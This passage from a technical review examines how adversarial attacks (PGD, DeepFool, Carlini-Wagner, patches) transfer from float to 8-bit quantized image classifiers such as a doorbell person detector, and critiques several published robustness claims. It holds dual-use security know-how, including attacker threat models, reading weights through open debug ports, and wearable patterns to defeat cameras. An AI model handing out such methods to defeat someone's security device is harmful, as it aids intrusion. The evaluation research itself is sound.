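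SPSA doesn't use the model's gradients either, yet it reduced accuracy to zero at 2 to 4 bits. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that its estimation method works better on noisy functions. SPSA also shifts all the pixels at once, which moves each activation further than shifting a single pixel does and so is more likely to change its quantized value.

### Rescaling the scores

The straight-through estimator doesn't help when the softmax is saturated. Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaling does, without changing the model's answers. It multiplies all the scores by a positive number β before the softmax, so that the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture becomes

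(p(β) − y) × β × J

where p(β) holds the new probabilities and J describes how the original scores change with each pixel. If β is too large, p(β) is practically equal to y and the first factor vanishes. If β is close to zero, the second factor does.

Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose β. The first sets the network's average signal strength (the mean singular value of βJ) to 1, then ensures that the correct class's probability is at most 0.99. For a two-class model whose scores differ by 20, this limit requires β to be at most ln(99)/20, or about 0.23. The second searches for the β at which the gradient changes most in response to small changes in the input.

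With either method, PGD reduced the accuracy of a network with one-bit weights from 27.0% to 0.0%. For a network with one-bit weights and activations, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 0.02% or less.

One of Athalye and colleagues' signs of gradient masking was absent in these networks, because PGD succeeded more often with larger perturbation budgets. However, more iterations didn't help, and attacks computed on the float network worked better than direct ones. A tester who checked only the effect of the budget would have missed the masking.

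For a person detector, the remedy can be simpler. With two classes, β changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so it matters only when the gradient would otherwise be too small for the computer to represent. Mahmood and colleagues avoided the softmax by using a loss based on the difference between the two scores. They adapted it from the AutoAttack loss that doesn't work with two classes, so their change also makes that part of AutoAttack usable on Visual Wake Words.

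### Two measurements of gradient similarity

Even if the integer model has a usable gradient, it might point in quite a different direction from the float model's gradient. The usual measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖) for gradients a and b, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Published values for comparisons with the float model are almost as far apart as possible.

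| Study | Network | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Pinto | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Costa and Pinto | Person detection | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Costa and Pinto | Coffee | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| *AERIAL* | EEGNet | not tested | 0.998 |
| *AERIAL* | ShallowConvNet | not tested | 0.996 |

Bernhard and colleagues also found values close to zero, but they trained a separate network for each bit width, so rounding may not be the cause. Costa and Pinto converted networks that were already trained, which makes their zeros much more surprising.

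Rounding is unlikely to have caused those zeros. A 16-bit grid is far finer than an 8-bit one, yet the similarity is 0.00 for both. Costa and Pinto also converted the integer models back to floating point before measuring, which removed the rounding of activations. In addition, the 8-bit person detector had only 2.2% accuracy on pictures that AutoAttack computed on the float model. Three of AutoAttack's four parts use gradients, and pictures computed by following the float model's gradient should rarely fool the integer model if the two models' gradients were at right angles.

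*AERIAL* used small networks for brain signals and compared gradients only on signals that both versions classified correctly. These differences between the studies could explain a modest gap, but a drop from 0.998 to 0.00 suggests a fault in the measurement.

The reconverted models may have had gradients of exactly zero. Cosine similarity is then undefined, but many programs return 0. The gradients could be zero if the conversion put the scores on too large a scale and saturated the softmax, though this would have to have happened in two networks and not in the coffee network. Alternatively, the program may have compared gradients for different pictures, or with the pixels in a different order. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, which would average out to 0.00.

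Costa and Pinto have published their code, so other researchers can check this. They would first confirm that each reconverted model gives nearly the same scores as the integer model it came from. They would then record the length of every gradient, set aside those that are zero, and repeat the comparison using the difference between scores instead of the loss.

Another check does not require the integer model's gradient. The tester moves every pixel four grid steps in the direction given by the float model's gradient and measures how much the correct class's lead shrinks in the integer model. A random pattern of the same size is the control. If the two models' gradients were unrelated, the float model's direction would shrink the lead no more than the random pattern.

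## Which attacks made on the float model still work on the integer model

Depending on the attack, adversarial images computed on the float person detector can fool the 8-bit integer version almost every time or less than a third of the time. Costa and Pinto rounded these images to the integer model's input grid and measured how many each model still classified correctly.

The table includes two attacks not yet described. JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map approach) changes a few pixel values by large amounts, starting with the most influential, until the label changes. EAD (the elastic-net attack) is a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also keeps the total size of the changes small.

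| Attack computed on the float model | Float | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| JSMA | 0.0% | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.1% | 32.3% | 50.5% |
| EAD | 0.0% | 35.8% | 52.9% |
| DeepFool | 7.5% | 49.9% | 69.9% |

AutoAttack and L∞ Carlini-Wagner transferred almost completely in Costa and Pinto's study, although they summarize their results as poor transfer and *Breaking TinyML* cites the study for that finding. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10, where the 8-bit model kept 5.6% accuracy under L∞ Carlini-Wagner and 9.8% under AutoAttack, but 75.7% under L2 Carlini-Wagner and 78.4% under DeepFool.

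After AutoAttack, the detector's accuracy was 2.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two classes. It gave the wrong answer for nearly every picture, whether or not the picture contained a person. The attack never used the integer model, and its L∞ budget of 0.004 let each colour value change by only about one grid step.

At that budget, the 8-bit detector's robust accuracy is therefore at most 2.2%, compared with 1.3% in the test on the float model. The float test was a good guide here, but both figures are close to zero, which leaves the two models little room to differ. A smaller budget, at which the float model still classified half of the pictures correctly, would be a harder test of whether the scores agree.

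### Changes smaller than a grid step

One reason for the split is that some attacks make changes too small to survive rounding. Dividing the average L2 change by the square root of the number of input values gives a typical change per value. A 96×96 colour picture has 27,648 values, and the square root of that is 166.3. For DeepFool, whose average L2 change was 0.22, the result is

0.22 / 166.3 = 0.00132, or 0.34 grid steps

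This calculation assumes a grid step of 1/255. The table gives the result for the four attacks that change most of the values in a picture.

| Attack | Average L2 change | Grid steps per value | 8-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.5% |
| DeepFool | 0.22 | 0.34 | 69.9% |
| AutoAttack | 0.56 | 0.86 | 2.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.81 | 1.24 | 3.3% |

Camera pixels start at values the integer model can represent exactly, so rounding undoes any change smaller than half a quantization step. The typical change is smaller than that for the two attacks that transferred badly and larger for the two that transferred well.

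DeepFool changes some pixels much more than others. The largest single change in a picture averaged 0.02, or about five grid steps, but all the changes in a picture added up to only 22.88 on average, which is 0.21 steps per value. At that average, at most 42% of the values can have moved by half a step or more, so rounding would restore at least 58% of them to their original values. Changes of between half a step and one step would grow to a full step, so rounding can strengthen parts of an attack while erasing most of it.

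AutoAttack's budget was 1.02 grid steps, so a change that uses the full budget rounds to one step and loses only 2% of its size. With a budget of 0.0019, just under half a step, rounding would have removed every change and the 8-bit detector would have looked perfectly robust. A small difference in budget around half a grid step can therefore reverse the result of such a test, whatever the network has learned.

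Costa and Pinto saw a threshold of this kind when they transferred PGD images on CIFAR-10 and the coffee dataset. As the perturbation budget grew, the accuracy of the float and 16-bit models fell smoothly and almost identically. The 8-bit model's accuracy stayed level until the perturbation reached a certain size, then fell in jumps.

PGD transferred much better to the 8-bit person detector, which is hard to explain from the published settings. The listed budgets are 0.0002 to 0.0008, at most a fifth of a grid step of 1/255. If the pictures started on that grid, rounding would have erased every change, and none of the 8-bit models should have lost accuracy. The listed budgets may be on a different scale from the rest of the settings.

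The person pictures may also have started off the grid, because shrinking a photograph to 96×96 pixels produces fractional values and some software keeps them. A change of a fifth of a step would then push about one value in five across a rounding threshold. The attack pushes all of them in a harmful direction, so much of its combined effect would survive. A doorbell camera, however, delivers whole numbers, and an attacker who can only alter those numbers must change them by at least one step.

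### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Input rounding can't explain the 16-bit results. The 16-bit grid is more than a hundred times finer than the 8-bit one, so even DeepFool's average change of 0.21 of an 8-bit step spans more than twenty 16-bit steps. Nearly all of the change reaches the 16-bit detector, yet it classified 49.9% of DeepFool's pictures correctly, compared with 7.5% for the float model.

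A more likely cause is that DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the float model's decision boundary. Costa and Pinto set it to overshoot by 0.8% of the distance travelled. An image that moved 0.22 to reach the boundary therefore ended only about 0.0018 past it, if the boundary is nearly flat there. Kiselev found that rounding weights to 8 bits moved the boundary of a digit-recognition network by a median of 0.0020. The network and inputs were different, but this result suggests that a shift of this size is realistic.

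The "16-bit" detector may also have 8-bit weights, because TensorFlow Lite's usual 16-bit mode stores activations in 16 bits but weights in 8. If so, rounding the weights could have shifted its boundary about as much as it shifted the 8-bit detector's.

This explanation implies, as a rough prediction, that about half of DeepFool's successes should still work on the integer model. The prediction assumes that the boundary shifts by more than DeepFool's small overshoot, and moves towards the original picture about as often as away from it. The adversarial picture falls back into its correct class only when the boundary moves away from the original.

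The accuracy that the 16-bit model loses, divided by the accuracy that the float model loses, gives an estimate of the surviving share. For person detection it is

(91.0 − 49.9) / (91.3 − 7.5) = 41.1 / 83.8 = 0.49

For CIFAR-10 it is 0.52, and both values are close to the predicted half. In the coffee network, however, 94% of the loss carried over. DeepFool had to make larger changes there, averaging 0.80, so the same 0.8% overshoot moved the pictures more than three times as far past the boundary. The boundary may also have moved less in that network.

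At 8 bits, the share of DeepFool attacks that still work drops to 0.25 for person detection and 0.11 for CIFAR-10. Rounding of the input seems to cause much of this further loss, because it undoes most of the small changes and so tends to pull each picture back towards the original. The shifted boundary seems to account for the loss at 16 bits, but a boundary that moves equally often in either direction would not push the share so far below half at 8 bits.

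JSMA is a useful check because its changes are far too large for rounding to erase. It altered about 46 values in each person picture by about 31 grid steps each, while rounding can change each value by at most half a step. Even so, the 16-bit detector classified 39.0% of the pictures correctly and the 8-bit detector 49.4%. JSMA stops when the float model's label changes, so a slight shift in the decision boundary can make this attack fail too.

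### Why the name of the attack is a poor guide

Minimum-norm attacks generally transfer worse than fixed-budget attacks, but two of Costa and Pinto's results are exceptions. The L∞ form of Square has a fixed budget, which allowed changes of nearly four grid steps. It reduced the float person detector's accuracy to 37.6%, the 16-bit version's to 63.2% and the 8-bit version's to 67.7%. About half of the accuracy loss carried over to the 16-bit version, much as for DeepFool. Square stops changing a picture once the label changes, so it leaves many pictures close to the decision boundary even though its budget allows larger changes.

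The L∞ form of Carlini-Wagner is a minimum-norm attack, yet its pictures left the 8-bit detector with only 3.3% accuracy. Costa and Pinto ran it for just ten iterations, which left few steps for shrinking a change that already worked. The average L2 distance between the original and altered pictures was 0.81, compared with 0.18 for the L2 form. The two distances aren't strictly comparable, because the L∞ form limits the largest single change rather than the L2 distance. Still, a 4.5-fold difference suggests that most of these pictures ended up well past the decision boundary.

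A short calculation shows how far past it an attack needs to go. Treat both models' boundaries as flat near the picture, and let d be the picture's distance from the integer model's boundary. The attack moves the picture a distance r along the float model's gradient. If the angle between the two models' gradients is θ, this brings the picture closer to the integer model's boundary by only r × cos θ. The picture fools the integer model if

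r × cos θ > d

The term cos θ is the cosine similarity of the gradients. If both boundaries are equally far away, DeepFool has r = 1.008 × d, so its images transfer only if the similarity is above 0.992. *AERIAL*'s value of 0.998 for an 8-bit brain-signal network would be high enough if the integer boundary were no more than about 0.6% farther away than the float one. If the boundaries were equally far away, an attack that goes two and a half times as far as necessary in the same direction would succeed with any similarity above 0.4.

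By this reasoning, DeepFool can reveal tiny differences between two models, so it is useful for checking how closely a converted model follows the original. But it is a bad choice for estimating how many adversarial examples the integer model has, because an image that no longer fools the model after conversion may need only a slightly larger perturbation.

### The same failure between two float models

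Minimum-norm attacks transfer badly even when neither network is quantized. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained several float networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They attacked one network and counted how many of the pictures that fooled it also fooled another, using only pictures that both networks had originally classified correctly. The table gives their results for ResNet18 trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method.

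| Attack | Average L2 change | Successes that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 1.41 | 89.9% |

The two Carlini-Wagner rows differ only in κ, the lead in score that the wrong class must have over the others. With the larger κ, transfer rose from 3.9% to 82.9%, and the average change to the picture became more than five times as large. Ravikumar and colleagues explain that when no lead is required, the attack makes changes tailored to the first network, which gets the resulting pictures wrong with little confidence.

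Poor transfer of DeepFool images to an integer model is therefore not evidence that using integers protected it. DeepFool transferred far better to Costa and Pinto's converted models than between these float networks. About half of its damage carried over to their 16-bit CIFAR-10 model, compared with 5.5% of its successes here. The measures differ slightly, but the gap is large. A converted network keeps most of the original's decision boundary instead of learning its own, as a network trained from a new start does.

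Raising κ does not always help, because κ measures a lead in scores, and the size of the change needed to reach a given lead varies between networks. When Ravikumar and colleagues trained the same networks with Adam, another common training method, only 25.1% of the κ = 30 pictures transferred. The average change was just 0.27, so these networks' scores must have risen very steeply beyond the boundary. PGD, with its fixed budget, transferred 98.2% of the time between the networks trained with Adam. For a test of an integer model, it is safer to fix the size of the change than the lead in scores.

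### Coarser networks and separate training

Bernhard and colleagues raised κ in the same way when they transferred Carlini-Wagner images to networks with 1 to 4 bits, trying values from 5 to 25 and reporting the best result. They ran ZOO, which has the same objective, with κ = 0. Both attacks succeeded almost every time on the float CIFAR-10 network. The 4-bit network correctly classified 32% of the transferred Carlini-Wagner images and 83% of the ZOO images.

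The contrast fits the idea that an attack needs to go well past the boundary to work on the integer model. But ZOO and Carlini-Wagner differ in how they obtain gradients as well as in κ, so their images may differ in other ways. Running Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 on the same pair of networks would have isolated the effect of κ.

Bernhard and colleagues give two reasons why most attacks transferred poorly in their tests. The first, which they call quantization shift, is that rounding can map an original value and its altered version to the same number, cancelling the attack. The second is that the gradients of the float and quantized networks point in different directions.

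Their own figures suggest that separate training mattered more than rounding. They tested the same pictures on networks with 4-bit weights and floating-point activations. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy.

| Attack computed on the float network | 4-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40% | 39% |
| Basic iterative method | 26% | 27% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ > 0 | 32% | 32% |
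| SPSA | 23% | 22% |
| ZOO | 83% | 83% |

Rounding the activations made almost no difference to any of the five results. These networks also left the input layer unquantized, so rounding at the input can't have erased the changes. The remaining possible explanations are weight rounding and the separate training of each network. Ravikumar and colleagues' results on float networks show that separate training alone is enough to stop most minimum-norm images from transferring.

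Ravikumar and colleagues report that quantizing the input significantly reduces attack transfer, while the effect of quantizing weights or activations depends on the architecture. The first result agrees with the rounding calculation for the person detector, where input changes of less than half a quantization step never reach the network.

Quantization can help attackers who don't have the float version of their target. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) reports that quantization makes attacks transfer less well between networks of the same architecture but better between networks of different architectures. The attacks used a budget of 16/255, which is far too large for rounding at the input to matter, and the benefit came from surrogates with extremely few bits. An outsider who has to guess the doorbell's architecture might therefore do better with a very low-bit surrogate than with a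 float one. When a manufacturer converts a known float network, both versions have the same architecture, and an ordinary float attack with enough budget already transfers to the integer version.

### Two attacks that failed on every version

Like the Boundary attack, GeoDA did not lower the accuracy of any version of the person detector, which stayed at about 91%. Costa and Pinto write that both attacks failed to produce adversarial examples, and they excluded both from their later tests on this network.

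*Breaking TinyML* attributes the failure of label-only attacks on the person detector to its two-class task. With ten classes, a picture may be close to any of several wrong answers, but with two there is only one boundary, so the attack may have to change the picture more to reach it.

The results of the other attacks contradict the idea that the boundary is far away. With the same L∞ budget of 0.004, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 1.3% on the float person detector and 7.1% on the float CIFAR-10 model. The L2 form of Carlini-Wagner needed a larger total change for person detection than for CIFAR-10 (0.18 compared with 0.08), but a person image has nine times as many values, so the typical change per value was smaller (0.28 grid steps compared with 0.37).

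Having only two classes should also make it easier to start a label-only attack. Costa and Pinto let the Boundary attack try up to 500 random noise pictures to find a misclassified starting point. The detector labels each noise picture either "person" or "no person", so any noise picture is a valid starting point for every correctly classified picture with the other label.

Starting from noise should therefore have worked for at least one of the two classes. For the other class, the attacker could start from an ordinary photograph with the opposite label. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between the starting picture and the original, and a simple search along that line will find where. The resulting change to the original may be large, but neither attack had a limit on its size. Since a working two-class model has suitable starting pictures for both classes, a complete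 failure on both points to a problem with the run.

The published distances support this. GeoDA changed an average of 829 values per picture in the float test, and the absolute changes added up to an average of 414.74. If every picture had looked like this average, the L2 distance would have been at least

414.74 / √829 = 14.4

The reported average L2 distance is 2.80, so GeoDA can't have changed all the pictures by similar amounts. The figures fit if it changed almost every value in about 3% of the pictures, by roughly half the pixel range each, and left the other 97% untouched. The average number of changed values per picture would then be about 829, which is 3% of 27,648. The average largest change of 0.03 also fits if each changed picture contains a change close to the full range.

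The Boundary attack's figures have a similar pattern. It changed an average of 2,765 values per picture, a tenth of the total, but the average L2 distance was only 0.02. It probably altered about one picture in ten and left the rest unchanged. The altered pictures may have been mostly from the 8.7% that the detector misclassified before the attack, which would explain why accuracy did not change.

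The published code may show why the attacks failed to start on the other pictures. Possible causes include a wrong label format, an unsuitable noise range, or a search that stopped too early. Whatever the cause, the 91% is not evidence that the person detector resists label-only attacks in either number format.

### The surrogate attack on the person detector

The surrogate attack in *Breaking TinyML* also works without scores, and it had some effect on person detection. It used the same number of queries and the same budget of eight grid steps as on CIFAR-10. The table gives the target model's accuracy.

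| Attack computed on the surrogate | 8-bit target | Float target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| FGSM | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| PGD | 75.7% | 74.4% |

So three quarters of the pictures survived a budget about eight times as large as the one AutoAttack needed to reduce the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's detector to nearly zero. The team suggest that the two-class boundary is harder to cross, which is also how they explain the failure of the label-only attacks. The more convincing explanation is that the surrogate was a poor copy of the target model.

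The best surrogate was 72.0% accurate and its target 85.6% in the same comparison, and the two agreed on 82.1% of the pictures. In a two-class task, if these three figures come from the same test pictures, how often both models were right, only the surrogate was, only the target was, or neither was can be calculated from them.

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 69.9% | 15.8% |
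| Target wrong | 2.2% | 12.3% |

Before the attack, the surrogate was wrong and the target right on 15.8% of all the pictures. That is more than one in six of the pictures the target got right, which are the ones an attacker would want to change. These pictures lie on the wrong side of the surrogate's boundary, so the surrogate's gradient may not point toward the target's boundary.

The 82.1% agreement is a weaker result than the 83.8% that the team reached on CIFAR-10, because random guessing would match about half of the answers on this two-class task but only about a tenth on CIFAR-10's ten classes. Agreement on ordinary pictures mostly shows that both networks get the easy ones right. It is little evidence of whether their gradients point the same way, which determines whether an adversarial picture transfers. The team nevertheless take the agreement as a sign that the surrogate had captured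 the boundaries needed for the attack.

The team gives two reasons why the surrogate may have learned too little. The 50,000 queries covered only half of the 100,000 training pictures, and each answer carried less information than on CIFAR-10. A "person" or "no person" label provides at most one bit, compared with 3.3 bits for one label out of ten.

The float results are further evidence against the 8-bit detector being robust. Attack pictures made on the surrogates lowered the float and 8-bit detectors' accuracy by about the same amount, and chance could explain the differences with 1,000 test pictures. Undefended float networks rarely keep three quarters of their answers under a good attack with this budget. If the attack was too weak to reveal the float model's vulnerability, its result on the 8-bit model can't show that the 8-bit model is robust.

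The relative strength of the two attacks fits as well. PGD normally does more damage than FGSM, but on the 8-bit target it did 2.3 points less. That difference is small enough to be chance, but PGD's extra steps could also plausibly have mostly exploited details of the surrogate's boundary that the target did not share.

The comparison with AutoAttack is weakened because each study trained its own detector, and Costa and Pinto's was about five points more accurate. *Breaking TinyML* had both the float and 8-bit versions of its detector, so it could easily have computed PGD on the float version, with the same budget of eight grid steps, and tested the result on the 8-bit version. This would have shown how much of the remaining 75.7% accuracy was due to the attack's use of a surrogate. If accuracy fell to a few percent, as Costa and Pinto's results suggest it would, the doorbell's apparent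 resistance would come from the attacker's lack of a good copy.

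## Whether a workstation test matches the device and its attacker

A doorbell's manufacturer has an exact copy of the doorbell's model, so it can run PGD on a workstation through simulated quantization. But the doorbell runs different code from the workstation and takes pictures with its own camera. An attacker may also know less than the manufacturer, or may be able to change only the scene in front of the lens. Any of these differences could make the workstation's result wrong for the device.

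### How well a simulation predicted a real board

*AERIAL* compared its simulated 8-bit networks with native versions compiled for a Jetson Orin Nano using NVIDIA's TensorRT software. The table gives averages over the nine people whose brain signals the networks classified.

| Native version compared with simulation | EEGNet | ShallowConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on ordinary signals | 97.42% | 94.91% |
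| Same answer on attacked signals | 97.84% | 94.98% |
| Difference in ordinary accuracy | −0.23 points | −0.93 points |
| Difference in accuracy under PGD | +0.19 points | +0.54 points |

The simulation predicted overall scores better than individual answers. ShallowConvNet gave a different answer on the board than in simulation for about one attacked signal in twenty, yet its accuracy under attack changed by only half a percentage point. Most of the differences must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

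The check used one training seed, and the attacked signals seem to have come from the simulation rather than from a search on the board itself.

TensorRT ran some operations in 32-bit floating point, including one of EEGNet's convolutions. An integer-only microcontroller has to round at those points too, using different software. The Jetson result is encouraging for simulation in general, but it can't show how closely a simulation matches a particular microcontroller.

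Small boards can also split a network between two kinds of code. On the Coral Micro, which has a Google Edge TPU accelerator, the compiler leaves unsupported operations to the main processor, according to *Transformer Redesign for Late Fusion of Audio-Text Features on Ultra-Low-Power Edge Hardware* (2025). TensorFlow Lite Micro then runs them. The code that rounds the numbers therefore changes partway through the network, even if the numbers stay in 8 bits throughout.

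### Exact sums, different rounding

Integer arithmetic removes one common source of differences between workstation and device results. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of the additions, and different processors add in different orders. Integer sums are the same in any order, as long as the accumulator doesn't overflow.

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) compared model outputs on four Raspberry Pi boards. On a single board, switching between two sets of routines changed a float model's outputs for all 1,000 test pictures, although no predicted label changed. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs on every board and with both sets of routines. Two much larger 8-bit networks also gave identical outputs for 500 pictures on two processors that use different instructions for multiplication.

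They also prove that a 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of up to 131,072 products of 8-bit numbers without overflowing. The longest sum in the standard person detector has 256 products, so overflow isn't a concern there.

However, Raspberry Pi boards have far more powerful processors than microcontrollers. The test of the larger networks also used the same library, XNNPACK, on both processors, so it couldn't reveal differences between libraries. Two libraries can compute the same sum and still round it differently when they rescale it for the next layer. In the example neuron from the opening section, the chip divides the accumulator by 600. An accumulator of 5,100 gives 8.5, which one library might round up to 9 and another to the nearest even number, 8.

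Converters also fuse layers, typically merging a convolution with the activation function that follows it. The integer model then rounds once where a simulation that quantizes the two layers separately would round twice. A faithful simulation has to round in the same places as the converted model.

The workstation can be less exact than the microcontroller. Some older instructions on x86 processors, the usual kind in workstations, add two products in a 16-bit register that can't hold a value above 32,767. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra give the example of 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900, which such a register would cut to 32,767. They base this on Intel's documentation and did not test an x86 machine.

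### One microcontroller that matched and one that did not

The best evidence from microcontrollers comes from Yadav's *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026). The main model was a MobileNetV2 that sorted 96×96 photographs into six kinds of scene. It had about 418,000 parameters, roughly twice as many as the standard person detector. Yadav compared the model's 8-bit outputs on two chips with those of TensorFlow Lite's reference routines, which define the expected result.

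On an ESP32-S3, all 120 output values for 20 photographs matched exactly. However, 111 of them lay at one end of the 8-bit range, where quite different scores can produce the same stored probability, which makes the match weaker evidence. Yadav therefore also compared the 120 scores before the softmax, none of which lay at a limit, and all of them matched.

On the ESP32-S3, the chip maker's library of fast routines wrote past the end of a memory buffer and crashed the board until Yadav patched it. The library also had a routine that ignored the lower limit of a fused activation for certain numbers of channels, though the deployed models didn't use it in that way. A simulation of the intended arithmetic would not have revealed either fault.

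The other chip was the RP2040 from the Raspberry Pi Pico. The table compares its outputs with the reference on the same 20 photographs.

| Model | Identical outputs | Same predicted class | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, width 0.5 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 steps |
| MobileNetV2, width 0.35 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 15 steps |
| Small convolutional network | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 16 steps |

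Each output step is 1/256, so a difference of 16 steps changes a probability by about 6 percentage points. The first layer to differ from the reference was the one that averages each channel over the whole picture. The convolutions before it, which ran on Arm's CMSIS-NN library, gave identical results. This is reassuring for the many products that use CMSIS-NN, which runs the person detector more than four times as fast as the reference routines on a Cortex-M4. The faulty averaging routine belonged to TensorFlow Lite Micro, and Yadav did not find the cause.

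The person detector also averages its channels, but it may use a different routine. *MicroFlow* (2024) tested the detector on the alternative runtime it describes, which supports averaging only through a separate operation called AveragePool2D. The layer outputs occasionally differed from TensorFlow Lite Micro's by one integer unit, and accuracy was very similar.

Running the converted file on a workstation doesn't guarantee the right arithmetic either. By default, TensorFlow Lite's Python interpreter uses faster routines instead of the reference ones. On the main model, the faster routines classified 262 of 300 photographs correctly and the reference routines 265, and six predictions differed. Across 430 models, the average difference was 0.009 percentage points, but on individual models the reference routines classified between 13 fewer and 8 more photographs correctly.

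Yadav used only ordinary photographs, so we have to infer the effect on attack results. Differences of a few steps can change the answer only for pictures close to the decision boundary, so they should barely affect robust accuracy under a strong fixed-budget attack. But if DeepFool's pictures fool the model on the workstation and not on the device, a rounding difference in one layer could fully explain it.

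### From the camera to the network

Even if the device computes the same function as the workstation, it may receive different pixels. *ML-EXray* (2021), a study of machine-learning deployment on edge devices, describes mistakes in resizing, normalization and orientation that lower accuracy and are hard to detect, because the program still runs and gives plausible answers.

*MLModelScope* (2020) measured one such mistake on ImageNet. Skipping the step that crops each picture to its centre changed accuracy by 1.45% to 7.5%, depending on the model. *SysNoise* (2023) found that changing the JPEG decoder between training and deployment lowered accuracy, because some decoders use a faster, less exact calculation. A doorbell may not decode JPEG files, since its camera can send pixels straight to the chip, but the photographs in Visual Wake Words come from JPEG files that other cameras produced.

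These studies measured ordinary accuracy, but preprocessing can also change the result of an attack test. Yadav's models scaled each pixel value p to p/127.5 − 1, and the converter chose an input scale of 2/255 and a zero point of −1. Dividing the scaled pixel by the input scale gives

(p/127.5 − 1) ÷ (2/255) = p − 127.5

Every whole pixel value therefore becomes a number exactly halfway between two integers. Pixel values of 101 and 102, for example, become −26.5 and −25.5. A program that rounds halves to the nearest even number turns both into −26, and adding the zero point gives −27 for both. Firmware that subtracts 128 from each pixel keeps them distinct, as −27 and −26. In practice, tiny floating-point errors may determine which way each value rounds.

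This matters for attacks because even a change of a hundredth of a grid step can push a pixel onto the next integer. In the earlier examples, by contrast, with a scale of 1/255 and a zero point of −128, rounding erased any change smaller than half a step. A workstation test with the halfway scaling could therefore count successes that depend on fractional pixel values, which an 8-bit camera can't produce.

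Some small cameras use a coarser grid than 1/255. A common format stores each pixel in 16 bits, with 5 for red, 6 for green and 5 for blue, so neighbouring red values are about eight steps of 1/255 apart. Converting images to this format would mostly erase an attack that changes each value by one step, and an attack limited to eight steps could move a red or blue value by little more than one level.

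Random sensor noise is less of an obstacle to a coordinated attack, because it largely cancels in a unit's sum, as rounding errors do. With 1,000 equally weighted inputs, noise with a standard deviation of three grid steps changes the sum by about 95 steps, while an attack of one step per input changes it by 1,000. The noise could easily undo an image altered by DeepFool, but it would rarely cancel a stronger attack whose changes reached the network intact. Getting precise changes through a lens is much harder than overcoming this noise.

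### What the attacker has

PGD through simulated quantization represents someone who knows the integer model's weights. Other attackers have less, and each kind calls for a different test.

| What the attacker has | Where it could come from | Suitable attack |
|---|---|---|
| Float version of the model | A published reference model | PGD on the float model, then tested on the integer model |
| Integer weights | Unprotected firmware | PGD through simulated quantization |
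| Scores | A device that reports its confidence | Square |
| Labels only | Any device whose reaction is visible | A surrogate or a label-only attack |

The float version can be easy to get. The targets in *Breaking TinyML* came from the public MLPerf Tiny suite, and if a company ships one of the suite's trained models unchanged, any attacker can get the original. Keeping the firmware secret would then offer little protection, since AutoAttack images computed on the float model fooled Costa and Pinto's 8-bit detector almost every time. Retraining the network would make the published version a less exact copy, but fixed-budget attacks could still transfer.

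An attacker can read the integer weights if the manufacturer leaves a debugging connection open. In their survey of TinyML security, Huckelberry and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers read the memory of consumer products from Amazon, Google, Samsung and others this way. They rate this attack as low in difficulty and 4.6 out of 10 in severity, slightly above the 4.2 they give adversarial examples. Many chips have a setting that blocks it. Researchers have also recovered network weights from microcontrollers by measuring electromagnetic signals during computation, but this takes much more skill.

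An attacker with access to the model's scores is probably the least realistic case for a doorbell, which needs only a yes-or-no output to ring or stay silent. The manufacturer, however, can read the scores during testing.

*Breaking TinyML* assumes an attacker who has temporary physical access to the device and can give it digital pictures directly, bypassing the camera. The attacker can watch the device's external reactions but need not extract its firmware. They know that the model uses 8-bit integers and have pictures similar to its training data. For person detection, the team estimate that the 50,000 queries needed to build a surrogate model would take half an hour to 2.2 hours, depending on the board.

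An attacker who can replace the camera signal of a victim's doorbell doesn't need an adversarial picture of a visitor, because they could send a picture of an empty porch. A more plausible attacker would buy the same model of doorbell, study it at home and then prepare something to wear or carry in front of other people's doorbells.

The team mention similar uses, such as stickers on number plates and patterns on clothing. Their experiments, however, used faint digital changes to the whole picture, including the background, which a visitor can't control. The results show that the network is vulnerable to these digital changes, but they don't show that someone could walk past its camera unnoticed.

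### Patches computed on one precision and tested on another

A patch attack can change the pixels in a small part of the image by any amount. It models a printed sign or a pattern on a shirt better than a faint change to every pixel does.

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, computed patches on float CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on versions with 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. Their untargeted patch measured 6×6 pixels, about 3.5% of the image, and counted as successful if it caused any wrong answer. A targeted patch had to make the network choose a specific class. They placed it at random positions and averaged ten runs. The table gives the success rates.

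| Network | Untargeted, float | Untargeted, 8-bit | Targeted, float | Targeted, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 85.45% | 83.23% | 84.71% | 49.61% |
| ResNet-56 | 86.55% | 78.47% | 84.40% | 56.69% |
| VGG-16 | 80.95% | 84.80% | 95.79% | 39.65% |
| VGG-19 | 88.17% | 76.29% | 95.71% | 52.04% |

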